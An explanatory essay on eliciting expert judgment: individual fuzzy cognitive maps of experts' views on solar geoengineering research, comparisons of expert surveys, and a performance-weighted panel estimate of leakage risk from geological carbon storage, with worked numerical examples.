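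Large volcanic eruptions also put particles into the stratosphere, and the planet has cooled after them. Andersson, Hansson and Fridahl note in *Expertise at the Limits of Quantified Risk* that these eruptions are the only natural precedent for solar geoengineering, and that some experts think only full-scale use could give statistically sound results. Most of what scientists know about its effects therefore comes from computer models.

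Few experts want to start solar geoengineering now, but they disagree over whether to study it. This is unusual, because people who disagree about an environmental policy can generally agree to fund research on it. Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering* recounts how Indigenous opposition organized around the Saami Council helped to stop an experiment that Harvard University had planned in northern Sweden. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many US state legislatures introduced bills from 2024 to 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research as well as use.

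Most arguments for and against research are claims about causes. Opponents say that research creates a community of scientists and institutions with an interest in deployment, which makes deployment more likely whether or not it is wise. They also say that the prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that research conducted mainly in rich countries would concentrate power there. Supporters answer that research might alarm people into cutting emissions faster, and that a government could deploy the technology even if nobody had studied it, but would then know less about the consequences.

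Economists defend research more generally by arguing that information can't have a negative value, because a decision-maker is free to ignore it. Rothman and colleagues cite an estimate that knowing how well solar geoengineering works would be worth as much as knowing the climate sensitivity. But information is only guaranteed not to have a negative value if learning about an option changes nothing else, which the opponents deny. If research reduces emissions cuts, the harm can exceed the value of what people learn.

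Andersson and colleagues quote a standard definition of deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts do not know, or policymakers cannot agree on, which model is right, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. These correspond to structural, parameter and value disagreement. The dispute over solar geoengineering involves all three.

### How the researchers built ten maps

Rothman and colleagues began by searching for publications on solar geoengineering research and kept the 256 about stratospheric aerosols. They closely read the 59 that dealt mainly with arguments for or against research, and identified 22 concepts, such as public concern about climate change, and 61 links between them. Each link had a direction but not yet a sign. For example, the researchers noted that research might affect emissions cuts but left open whether it would raise or lower them.

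They treated in-lab research and small-scale field research as separate concepts. In-lab research means computer simulations, laboratory chemistry and social science. Small-scale field research means outdoor tests with a trivial effect on the climate, about a millionth of a watt per square meter or less. Doubling carbon dioxide has an effect roughly four million times as large, so almost nobody could object to such a test because of its effect on the climate. Objections are usually about what the test might lead to.

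The researchers drew their pool of possible participants, just over 250 scholars, from the people who had written the publications. They added the initiators and first signatories of a call for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, because some opponents had published nothing on the subject. Ten people completed both the survey and the interview. Seven worked in universities, two in nonprofit organizations and one in government, and their fields ranged from the physical sciences to the humanities.

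Each survey question asked how an increase in one concept would directly affect another. Experts could choose one of seven answers, from "strongly decrease" through "no effect" to "strongly increase", or answer "I don't know". After each block of questions, they could name factors that the researchers had missed. The paper reports 61 links, but the questionnaire in its appendix covers only 46, perhaps because some questions stand for more than one link.

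The answers gave each arrow a sign and a strength, producing one map per expert. Each expert then reviewed their map with the researchers in a private online interview and could add or delete concepts and change any arrow. The researchers also checked each map against the expert's survey answer on whether more research would raise or lower the risk to society in 2050 and 2100, counting direct and indirect effects together. When the two differed, they discussed the conflict with the expert. Morgan's interviewers challenge climate scientists with published results, whereas these researchers used the expert's own earlier answers.

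### How a fuzzy cognitive map computes an effect

The diagrams are fuzzy cognitive maps. Each arrow represents an influence and has a sign and a strength, so researchers can calculate the effect of a change. Researchers convert each answer to a number between −1 and +1. On one possible scale, "somewhat increase" becomes 0.33, "increase" becomes 0.67 and "strongly increase" becomes 1, with negative numbers for decreases.

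The simplest way to calculate one factor's total effect on another is to multiply the strengths along each path from the first to the second, then add the products. Suppose an expert thinks that research affects the net benefit to society in two ways. Research makes it easier to limit warming, with a strength of 0.5, and limiting warming increases net benefit, with a strength of 0.6, so this path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Research also affects emissions cuts, with a strength *w*, and emissions cuts increase net benefit, with a strength of 0.8, so this path contributes 0.8*w*. The total effect is 0.30 + 0.8*w*.

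| Effect of research on emissions cuts (*w*) | Path through limiting warming | Path through emissions cuts | Total effect on net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.30 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| −0.375 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.6 | +0.30 | −0.48 | −0.18 |

Two experts can agree on three of the arrows and on the sign of the fourth, yet reach opposite conclusions. The one who thinks research would slightly weaken emissions cuts should support research, and the one who thinks it would weaken them a lot should oppose it. Averaging their values of *w* gives −0.35 and a total of +0.02, which matches neither expert's view.

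The maps also contain loops. In the survey's list, deployment can improve understanding, which can improve the governance of research, which can strengthen the constituency for deployment, which can lead to more deployment. If each of these four arrows had a strength of 0.5, an initial push of 1 would come back as 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and after another round as 0.004. The total would settle at about 1.07. If each arrow had a strength of 1, the push would come back at full strength each round, and the total would grow without limit.

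Programs for fuzzy cognitive maps therefore work in steps. At each step, the program recalculates every concept by adding up the effects of the concepts that point to it, then passes the sum through a function that keeps it within fixed limits. It repeats this until the values stop changing. To see the effect of research, the user runs the map normally, runs it again with research held at a high level, and compares the results.

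One common choice for the limiting function is the hyperbolic tangent, which hardly changes small numbers and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. In the invented example with research held at 1, it changes the totals from +0.22 and −0.18 to about +0.20 and −0.15. The verdicts stay the same, but they may change near the tipping point. If *w* is −0.37, simple multiplication gives +0.004 and the hyperbolic tangent version gives −0.006. A small total therefore shows little, because its sign can depend on the software.

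The totals also can't be read as probabilities or amounts, because the answer "increase" has no unit and two experts with the same belief may choose different answers, as the Environmental Protection Agency's advisers did with the word "likely". So a total of +0.22 shows the direction of an expert's beliefs, but not that the expert expects twice as much benefit as someone whose map gives +0.11.

A map also can't show an expert's uncertainty about an arrow. Suppose an expert thinks *w* is equally likely to be −0.1 or −0.6. The nearest single value is about −0.35, and with that value the map shows an effect close to zero. But the expert thinks research would do either clear good or clear harm, and would learn a lot from a study of how people react to the research.

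### What the ten maps showed

Four of the ten experts supported both in-lab and small-scale field research, three supported only in-lab research, and three opposed both.

Believing that the world is heading past 2 °C does not by itself make an expert support solar geoengineering research, though people often explain the split by beliefs about whether the world will need the technology. Rothman and colleagues asked the experts whether it is technically and economically feasible to stay below 1.5 °C or 2 °C of warming, without first overshooting, by cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the air. The less feasible they thought this was, the more strongly they generally supported in-lab research. Opposition to field research was more common than opposition to in-lab research, whatever the experts thought about the targets, and some opposed even in-lab research although they thought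 the targets were out of reach.

A larger survey supports that caution. *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (2019) reports that climate experts who expected severe global damage from climate change were more opposed to geoengineering, while those who expected severe damage in their home country were more supportive.

The researchers then ran three scenarios on each map. When they increased in-lab research, the net risk to society fell on the maps of all seven supporters and rose on the maps of all three opponents. When they increased field research, the maps again matched each expert's stated position, after changes made during the interviews. In the third scenario, someone deploys solar geoengineering without prior research. Most experts on both sides agreed that this would teach people about its effects but increase the net risk, because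 of political dangers and possible harm to the climate. Only one expert expected a net reduction in risk.

The perfect match between maps and positions does not show that the reasons in the maps produced the experts' opinions, because the experts could remove conflicts during the interviews. An expert who has publicly opposed field tests, for example, can make a map match that position by strengthening one arrow. The maps could still help experts explain their reasons. A better test would count how many maps matched before the interviews and report which arrows the experts changed.

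The researchers also assumed that people support research because they expect it to benefit society on balance. One supporter compared restricting lab research to restricting free speech. Someone can hold that view without expecting any particular benefit, and no arrow in a map of consequences can represent it.

In their comments, experts within the same camp disagreed with one another. Two opponents of in-lab research would accept a moderate amount but objected to large investments, which they saw as a distraction from more urgent climate research. A few opponents of field research thought it was necessary for understanding the method but wanted governments to set up international oversight and funding first. One supporter replied to such demands that if the world waits for democratic and effective governance, it will never use the technology, even if it proves safe. Another supporter wanted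 field tests to go through an ordinary environmental impact assessment. One opponent expected field tests to add little knowledge while greatly increasing overconfidence.

Several of these people would change their minds if a condition were met, so counting votes for and against leaves out part of their view. The survey had a place for conditions, but a causal map describes the consequences of research in the world as it is. To include a condition such as effective oversight, the researchers would need to run the scenario twice, with and without oversight.

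The researchers warn against generalizing from ten people. They called the paper a work in progress and were preparing a fuller version for peer review, but none seems to have appeared. The paper prints one expert's map as an example, without its numbers, and offers the detailed analysis on request. Readers can therefore see that the maps give opposite verdicts, but not which arrows cause the difference. The researchers could find out by swapping one arrow at a time between a supporter's map and an opponent's and recording which swaps reverse the verdict.

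### What fixed questions can and cannot find

Most studies of expert opinion on solar geoengineering ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. For *Elicitation of US and Chinese expert judgments show consistent views*, Dai, Burns and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 US and 13 Chinese climate experts face to face. They chose some at random from IPCC report authors and added others whom those experts recommended. They found few significant differences between the two groups' numerical judgments, although earlier writing had stressed reasons why China and Western democracies might differ. The groups did differ on some topics, including their preferred climate and the best forum for international regulation.

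With 13 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. If nine Americans and five Chinese experts had answered yes to a question, an exact test would give a P value of about 0.24. A split of ten to four would barely pass the usual 0.05 threshold. So the study is good evidence against a sharp national divide, but only weak evidence that the two groups agree.

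Irvine, Burns and colleagues, in *Expert judgements on solar geoengineering research priorities and challenges*, consulted 72 specialists, most of them natural scientists. Sixty-one answered an online survey, and 36 people, some of whom had not taken the survey, attended a meeting in Washington in December 2018. The researchers collected individual answers before the meeting, as Morgan proposes the IPCC should do. The specialists divided research effort among several goals, giving on average 33% to how the Earth system would respond, 27% to effects on society and ecosystems, 17% to human and social questions, and 15% to developing or improving methods.

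Specialists with ten or more publications on the subject gave nearly the same priorities as the others. The researchers then asked the specialists to design their own climate policy, choosing how far to cut emissions and whether to add solar geoengineering. Of the 38 who answered, 22 included it. Six of the 15 with ten or more publications did so (40%), as did 16 of the other 23 (70%). Irvine and colleagues suggest that people who have done more research on solar geoengineering are less supportive of using it. That may be true, but an exact test on these counts gives a P value of about 0.10, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

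Dai and colleagues asked the same question of 26 climate experts, most of whom worked on other parts of climate science, and only four included solar geoengineering. The share in favor was therefore 15% among people outside the field, 70% among people with some publications in it and 40% among the most published. A single question cannot show whether people become more skeptical as they learn, or whether people with different views choose to enter the field and stay in it.

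The meeting also showed that the specialists had made very different assumptions about when governments might have to decide on deployment, a difference the survey questions had not brought out. Some thought demands for action could come soon, others expected them in a few decades, and others never expected them. Those who assumed a short timeline wanted research on practical questions about deployment, while those who assumed a long one wanted a better general understanding. In an individual map, the researchers could have drawn the timeline as a factor with an arrow to research priorities. The survey recorded only the percentages, so two specialists could have given the same percentage for different reasons.

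The two studies agree on the size of the research budget. Both the climate experts and the solar geoengineering specialists wanted to spend about 5% of climate science budgets on solar geoengineering research, compared with about 0.3% in 2018. But the studies share several authors, including David Keith. Irvine and colleagues recruited participants from a scientific conference and from their own contacts, and they acknowledge their professional interest in research funding. Their sample includes many people who already do this research, and all 61 survey participants would have given it some money.

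Broader surveys show much less support for using the technology. SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* reports on a 2025 New Scientist survey, which invited nearly 800 contributors to the latest IPCC assessment and received 120 answers. Two thirds expected a country or private group to attempt large-scale deployment this century. Asked about a future in which emissions made it certain that warming would pass 2 °C, 21% thought the world should consider deployment and 64% disagreed. Almost half supported small outdoor experiments, and 81% wanted a new international treaty. An expert could therefore expect deployment, oppose it, and want a treaty for both reasons. The percentages may not represent climate scientists in general. Only about 15% of those invited answered, and one in ten respondents had avoided contributing to such research to protect their reputation.

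For *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering* (2026), researchers interviewed 33 climate experts in the US and 30 in India. They asked open-ended questions and had the experts divide 100 points among four responses to climate change. Of the experts, 3% supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it. On average, the Indian experts gave solar geoengineering fewer than five points and the US experts gave it about three, with nearly all the rest going to cutting emissions and adapting to warming. The interviews took place in June and July 2021, five years before publication, and the researchers ask whether opinions have changed since.

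A survey question can also hide a position by combining options that some experts judge differently. According to Schiff's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Update*, in November 2025 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung asked scientists whether they would allow research on stratospheric aerosols and, separately, whether they would allow their use. But the research question covered laboratory experiments, computer modeling and limited field experiments together. The three experts in the mapping study who supported lab work and opposed field tests could not have answered it accurately.

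### Separating facts from values

Keith (2021), who directed Harvard's solar geoengineering program at the time, proposed another way to handle the dispute. He wants experts to separate their scientific, political and ethical judgments, with the help of an organized list of concerns. He thinks experts may differ more sharply on this subject than on any other in climate policy, and that they often mix these judgments. When an expert calls research a good or bad idea, the listener gets a single verdict that combines all three.

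Two experts who disagree about a field experiment might then find that they agree on how many people the falling particles would kill through air pollution, or how many deaths a cooler summer would prevent. They would still disagree about the experiment, but the audience could see where the disagreement lies. An audience that does not share the expert's values could apply its own. People in a hot, poor country might care more about quick relief from heat, while people in a cool, rich country might worry more about risks in the distant future. Keith accepts that nobody can completely separate facts from values.

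A fuzzy cognitive map partly separates facts from values, because it splits one verdict into dozens of arrows, but several of the arrows still combine the two. In the mapping study, every path from research to harm ends in an arrow into "negative societal effects", unless the expert adds a new one. That concept covers water, crops, disease, migration, politics and fairness, and it includes both the size of the effects and who suffers them. An expert who rates the link between temperature and harm as strong may expect larger crop losses, or may care more about the people who would lose the crops.

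The concept "judiciousness" has the same problem. The definition describes careful decision-making that maximizes net benefits and prevents one country from acting alone or too early. Two experts could agree that more public participation would slow a decision but disagree about whether the slower decision is more judicious. On the map, this would look like a disagreement about what public participation does.

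The shared list of concepts made the ten maps comparable, but it can also hide larger differences between the experts, which was Stoto's objection to a single diagram. Only two concepts on the list, global temperature and the physical side effects of the particles, lead directly to harm. An expert who thinks deployment would cause harm by provoking a conflict between countries has to add that arrow. The researchers invited such additions, and the expert whose map appears in the paper made some. But a busy participant facing a long questionnaire may answer the questions and leave the blank boxes empty, so the arrows on the list will tend to appear on every map.

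The list also came from publications, most of them by people who study solar geoengineering, and some opponents state their main objections elsewhere. Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons for opposition that governments, civil society groups and academics gave in policy documents, declarations and other texts, and identified eight that recur. They write in a summary on the website of the campaign for a non-use agreement that governments tend to stress legal duties and the danger to emissions cuts, while civil society groups more often stress colonial history and the integrity of the Earth. Academic critics often argue that nobody could govern the technology fairly for as long as it would be used, and that trying to engineer the climate is hubris. The researchers are not neutral, since one of them, Frank Biermann, has publicly argued against research, but they quote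 opponents' own accounts of their reasons.

Some of these reasons would fit on a map. "Nobody could govern it fairly" is a prediction, and an expert can express it as a weak or missing arrow into "democratic and inclusive governance". The integrity of the Earth is a value, and the maps in the 2023 study have no concept for it. Other opponents reject the technology in any circumstances. Legal Planet describes their position as categorical, though they support it with many predictions about side effects and reckless use. Changing those predictions one at a time on a map would show whether the position depends on them. If an expert still objected after all of them had changed, the objection would rest on a value.

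A group can also build one diagram that contains both sides. *A system dynamics framework for untangling solar radiation modification perceptions* (2026) uses published work and discussions with expert stakeholders in Brazil to draw the feedback loops that strengthen support or opposition. One loop shows how the prospect of solar geoengineering can weaken emissions cuts, and the diagram also sets the benefits of rapid cooling against concerns about fairness. But it doesn't show which expert believes which arrow, or how strongly. In the invented example, both experts would accept a diagram with a minus sign on the arrow from research to emissions cuts, so it would not show why they disagree.

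Keith's list and the individual maps could complement each other. Researchers could replace the arrow from temperature to "negative societal effects" with separate arrows for heat deaths, crop losses and so on, with one set for rich countries and another for poor ones. Each expert would estimate these effects and then say how much weight each effect deserves. Readers could replace the weights with their own and run the map again.

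## A pooled range for leakage from carbon storage

Carbon capture and storage means collecting carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and injecting it deep underground, where it should stay for thousands of years. Nobody has watched a storage site for nearly that long, so estimates of how often sites will leak depend heavily on judgment. In March 2015, a team led by Patricia Larkin of the University of Ottawa asked an international panel for those estimates. The team merged the panel's answers into one range, giving more weight to experts who did well on a test, whereas the geoengineering researchers had drawn a separate map for each expert.

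### How stored carbon dioxide could escape

Operators compress the captured carbon dioxide until it is nearly as dense as a liquid, send it through a pipeline and inject it down a well. Most of the planned storage would use saline aquifers, deep layers of porous rock filled with salty water. Carbon dioxide is lighter than the water, so it rises until it meets the caprock, a layer that fluids can hardly pass through. Over centuries some of it gets stuck in the pores, some dissolves and some turns into minerals, so the risk of a leak should fall in the long run. In the meantime the carbon dioxide spreads out under the caprock and has more chances to reach a weak point.

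The weak point might be a badly sealed old well, a natural fault, or a crack opened by the injection pressure. Leaking gas or displaced brine can contaminate drinking water. In high concentrations carbon dioxide suffocates people and animals, and US workplace guidance treats 4% in the air as immediately dangerous to life. A large leak would also return the stored carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. *Uncertainty in risk issues for carbon capture and geological storage* (Larkin, Gracie and colleagues, 2019) cites projections in which up to 3,000 saline aquifer projects supply 12 to 14% of the world's cumulative emission cuts by 2050. With that many projects, even a rare type of accident would matter.

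### The panel and its questions

The team recruited twelve specialists from universities and government research centers in Canada, the United States, Europe, Australia and Saudi Arabia. Their fields included fluid mechanics, geophysics, well integrity and risk assessment. They met by video for part of the day on two consecutive days. One expert withdrew after the first day, saying they didn't know the subject well enough, and the team excluded their answers.

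Before giving any numbers, the panel agreed on what the questions meant. A minor leak is light and slow but escapes the storage formation, a major leak requires someone to intervene, and a catastrophic leak causes significant damage to infrastructure or forces an evacuation. The experts were to imagine a generic site in an area of low to medium population, away from big cities, that the operator had properly selected, studied and designed. These agreements prevented the spurious differences that Stoto found among the gas terminal assessments. But they also excluded careless siting, which could cause a real project to leak.

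Each expert entered a median and a 90% credible interval for each quantity in a spreadsheet. The experts also rated 29 hazards for likelihood and severity on five-point scales. After seeing preliminary results in a third video conference, they agreed that several questions needed clarifying. The team sent out a written explanation, and each expert answered those questions again alone. The storage leakage figures come from this second round.

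### How performance weighting works

Larkin's team used the classical model, the best-known version of performance weighting, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. The analyst asks the experts test questions from their own field. The experts should not know the exact answers, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them. Larkin's panel answered 18 such questions. The team dropped two, on capture and transport, because the answers did not help to tell the experts apart, and used the other 16 for scoring.

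The first part of the score is calibration, which measures how well an expert's probabilities match the true answers. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. An appendix based on Cooke's courses, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the gap between these expected shares *p* and the observed shares *s* over *N* questions as

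2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would have a gap at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is a rough approximation with so few questions.

With 16 questions, the expected counts are 0.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 0.8. If an expert's actual counts are 1, 7, 7 and 1, the gap is only 0.10 and the score is about 0.99. If they are 4, 4, 4 and 4, the gap is 16.3 and the score is about 0.001, because the expert's 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time.

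| Invented expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Ranges too wide | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Estimates usually too low | 0 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Ranges far too narrow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.001 |

An expert could do fairly well on calibration by giving enormous ranges every time. The second part of the score, information, therefore rewards ranges that are narrow compared with a background distribution covering everything the panel considered possible. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, but sets it to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the test questions. With this weighting rule, experts can expect their best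 scores over many questions by stating what they really believe.

Calibration affects the product of the two scores much more than information does. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. In one study they describe, nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species in the Great Lakes. The expert with the most informative estimates had a calibration score of about two in a billion and got no weight. Only two experts were above the cut-off. One scored 0.45 on calibration and the other 0.10, but the second gave narrower ranges, so their weights were 0.65 and 0.35.

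The analyst then mixes the experts' distributions in proportion to their weights. Averaging the percentiles instead would be a mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval of 5 to 6, which lies outside both. Mixing the distributions gives a range that covers nearly all of 0 to 11.

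### The leakage estimates

For the first 50 years of a project, the pooled estimates of leakage from storage were:

| Type of leak | Median | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 13 | 1 in 1,520 to 1 in 1.4 |
| Major | 1 in 1,030 | 1 in 96,400 to 1 in 35 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 10,300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 83 |

The upper end of the interval for major leaks is more than 2,700 times the lower end. For catastrophic leaks the ratio is about 12,000.

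If operators build all 3,000 projects, about three would have a major leak within 50 years at the median probability, 86 at the top of the interval, and almost certainly none at the bottom. The median is a poor basis for predicting the total because the expected number of leaks depends on the average probability, which a few high values can raise well above the median. If the upper half of the pooled distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average probability is about 1 in 130 and the expected number of major leaks is about 23. A compensation fund based on the median could be far too small.

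The medians hardly changed with time. For major leaks they were 1 in 1,030 in the first 50 years, 1 in 890 in years 51 to 499 and 1 in 1,200 after that. But the middle period is nine times as long as the first, so these answers imply that the annual risk falls about eightfold between the two, from roughly 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 400,000. That agrees with earlier research in which the risk falls as more carbon dioxide becomes trapped. The same pattern would appear if the experts thought of a major leak as a one-in-a-thousand event and gave that answer for every period.

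Two other answers suggest that the experts were not making fine distinctions. The team asked separately about major leaks that do measurable harm to people or the environment. The median for the first 50 years was again 1 in 1,030. For the period after year 500 it was 1 in 1,140, which would make a harmful major leak slightly more likely than a major leak of any kind. That is impossible, but the discrepancy is small compared with the intervals, and Larkin and colleagues warn against reading exact meaning into the figures.

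### What the single range hid

The team reports that the panel split into "two schools of thought". Some experts thought leaks were fairly likely and others much less likely, most noticeably for minor leaks. Some individuals gave much narrower ranges than the group's. The width of the pooled interval therefore reflects both disagreement among the experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and the table cannot show how much comes from each.

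When a panel splits like this, the pooled median can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose expert A is sure that the chance of a leak is between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300, and expert B is sure that it is between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100,000. The median is in A's range if A has 51% of the weight, but drops to B's range, at least ten times lower, if A has 49%. A small change in the two experts' test scores could therefore turn a worrying estimate into a reassuring one.

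Suppose we use the pool as a reference model to judge a resident's claim that a planned site nearby will probably leak a little within 50 years. The claim is exaggerated relative to the median of 1 in 13, but the interval reaches 1 in 1.4, so the panel gives some probability to values that would make the claim true. A leaflet that corrected the resident would present one camp's view as the panel's.

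The pool also included a question about values, although the panel had agreed that the exercise would not judge what level of risk is acceptable. The companion paper, *Risk management in carbon capture and geological storage* (2019), reports how likely the experts thought regulators should allow each type of leak to be. The pooled medians were 1 in 202 for minor leaks, 1 in 4,060 for major leaks and 1 in 399,000 for catastrophic ones. The panel therefore expected catastrophic leaks in the first 50 years about 39 times as often as it thought regulators should allow, though the comparison is loose because the threshold question did not specify a period. The experts again split into high and low camps, and the weights came from a test of technical knowledge. Mandl and Lathrop's objection to analysts deciding what risk is acceptable applies here too.

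The team had to discard two sets of questions. The first was about earthquakes caused by injection. Some experts' answers showed little grasp of seismology, and some contradicted their own answers to related questions. Analysts would normally leave such experts out, but doing so here would not have left an adequate panel. The test questions covered how a storage site performs and whether it contains the gas, so they could not be expected to reveal this weakness. The analysts noticed it because they knew the subject. The second set was about how likely a leak was to cause each of five levels of harm. The experts had apparently understood these questions in different ways, and a second round did not resolve this.

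The strangest result the team kept was the worldwide storage capacity of saline aquifers. The pooled median was 28 billion tonnes, less than the 32 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and industry emitted in 2010 alone. The IPCC's 2005 special report on carbon storage had given a low estimate of 1,000 billion tonnes. The US Department of Energy's 2015 low estimates were 2,379 billion tonnes for the United States and 28 billion for Canada. The panel also estimated that horizontal wells could reach about 7.5% of an aquifer's theoretical capacity. Even 7.5% of the American low estimate would be 178 billion tonnes, about six times the panel's figure for the whole world.

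The 90% interval for capacity ran from 0.1 billion to 76,000 billion tonnes. Two projects that each inject a million tonnes a year for 50 years would use up the capacity at the low end. Larkin and colleagues observe that 28 billion tonnes might be less than the 94 billion that the International Energy Agency envisaged storing by 2050. A simpler explanation is that many of the experts, who mostly study how individual sites behave, did not know the global figure. The equal-weight pool had a higher median, closer to the published estimates, so weighting did not help here.

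One panel member suggested that experts in carbon dioxide storage may not exist yet. The panel's judgments were more useful for ranking hazards. When the team multiplied likelihood by severity, only one of the 29 hazards scored as high risk: wells that are unknown or can't be located. Leaks from abandoned wells ranked third. Someone drawing an influence diagram of storage could use that ranking to decide which arrows to draw first. But the top hazard rated only medium risk when the team placed it on a grid of likelihood and severity, so the label depends on where the analyst sets the boundaries.

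### The evidence for and against performance weighting

The case for testing experts is strong. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. Only 87 of 320 experts scored above the usual 0.05 threshold for calibration, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Most panels had at least one well-calibrated expert, but peers do not reliably identify them. In other studies, experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publication records better than they matched performance.

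The differences in the experts' performance also seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues used 49 studies with 530 experts to test whether some experts had been lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, giving each artificial expert a random mixture of the panel's answers. If the differences were luck, the original panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in only two or three studies. It did so in 20. They estimate, though, that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

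It is harder to show that weighting improves the final answer. The pool usually scores well on the test questions, but the analyst chose the weights to fit those same questions, and the true answers to the study's main questions seldom become known. Researchers therefore hold back some test questions, compute the weights from the rest and test the pool on the ones held back.

Clemen held back one question at a time, as did Lin and Cheng. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against weighting. Suppose an expert's intervals miss 6 of 16 true values, three on each side, with the other ten split evenly around the median, for a calibration score of about 0.04. Removing one miss raises the score on the remaining 15 questions to about 0.10. The expert's weight therefore goes up just when the pool has to predict the question the expert got wrong.

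Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on questions not used to set the weights. The later review held back about a fifth of each study's test questions, in every possible combination, and found an advantage in 42 of 49 studies. But the comparison uses the product of calibration and information. The performance-weighted pools had worse calibration on average, 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting, and came out ahead because their ranges were narrower. Readers who mainly want a range that contains the truth might reasonably prefer equal weights, while those who need a tighter range and can accept slightly worse calibration might prefer performance weights.

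Much of the benefit also comes from asking experts for distributions, which does not require testing them. In the 49 studies, a simple average of the experts' medians typically had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight pool. This implies that equal weighting had errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting (1.65/1.46 ≈ 1.13).

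The weights can be unstable. In 13 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used form of the method gave all the weight to a single expert. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights ranging from 0 to 100%. The reviewers conclude that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights. Larkin's panel was smaller and also had 16 test questions, so there is little reason to think its weights were more stable.

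Cooke devised the method and is an author of both reviews. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied it to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef from a study that had originally used equal weights. They found that weighting can improve judgments but that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance. They think the method's main merit is that it lets analysts check which pool best represents the uncertainty, even if that turns out to be the equal-weight one. They think decision-makers should judge whether this justifies the time and effort.

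All of this depends on finding good test questions. General-knowledge questions won't work, because specialists answer them no better than other people do, and their scores don't predict how well they judge their own subject. For carbon storage, the team could use published measurements from comparable sites, but for unprecedented events, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, it is unclear what the questions would be.

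### Judgments that shifted without new information

Pooling by formula is partly meant to avoid relying on experts to talk until they agree, a method that Colson and Cooke note can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics. One risk is herding, in which members move toward the group's view simply because the group holds it.

Risk judgments in a storage assessment can change without new evidence. In a 2012 study by Polson and colleagues, experts rated the risks at two model storage sites in Scotland several times during the project. They judged most risks to be low from the start, and new information reduced their uncertainty further. But as Larkin and colleagues recount, their judgments on some issues changed although they had learned nothing new about them. Polson's team called for research into the causes. The experts may have been herding, grown used to the sites, or used the same five-point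 scale differently when they rated the risks again. Whatever the cause, a reference model diagram built from their final ratings might differ from one built from their first ratings for reasons unrelated to the geology.

As precautions, Larkin's team had the experts fill in their spreadsheets individually and did not identify them in the charts. But the experts saw preliminary results before answering the leakage questions again, so they could have moved toward the group. They evidently did not move very far, since the two schools of thought remained.

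One way to detect herding is to collect private estimates before any discussion, as Morgan proposed for the IPCC. Hemming and colleagues' protocol also collects new private estimates afterwards, which shows how far each expert moved. In the Delft approach, an expert who copies a badly calibrated colleague gets a worse score, but this safeguard only works on questions with known answers.

### Comparison with the storage record

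The panel's median estimates of how much carbon dioxide a site will keep agree with the IPCC's, as Larkin and colleagues point out. The IPCC's 2005 report suggested that storage sites would retain more than 99% of the carbon dioxide over 1,000 years. The panel's median for saline aquifers was 99.8%, with a 90% interval of 87 to 100%. For oil fields where operators inject the gas to push out more oil, the median was almost identical but the interval began at 54%. The medians alone don't show the risk of larger losses. The lower bound for saline aquifers means the pooled answers gave a 1 in 20 chance that a typical site would lose 13% or more.

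Assessments of particular projects gave lower risks than the panel gave for a generic project. Shell's documents for its Quest project in Alberta estimated no leakage from storage. The application for FutureGen, a planned project in the United States, put the frequency of an eruption at less than one in a million per 5,000 years. These figures may be right for those sites, where engineers had data on the rock. But they came from the companies or consortia that wanted permission to build, and the gas terminal studies showed that an assessor can get a very low number by leaving out a rare event.

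According to Larkin and colleagues, only two large saline aquifer projects had operated for a decade by 2018, and two more had begun since 2015. A 2015 review found no direct evidence of significant leakage from existing sites, which is reassuring but barely tests the panel's estimates for major leaks. If the chance per project were as high as 1 in 35, there would still be an 89% chance that all four projects avoided a major leak. About 100 projects would have to run for 50 years each without a major leak to make that rate implausible.

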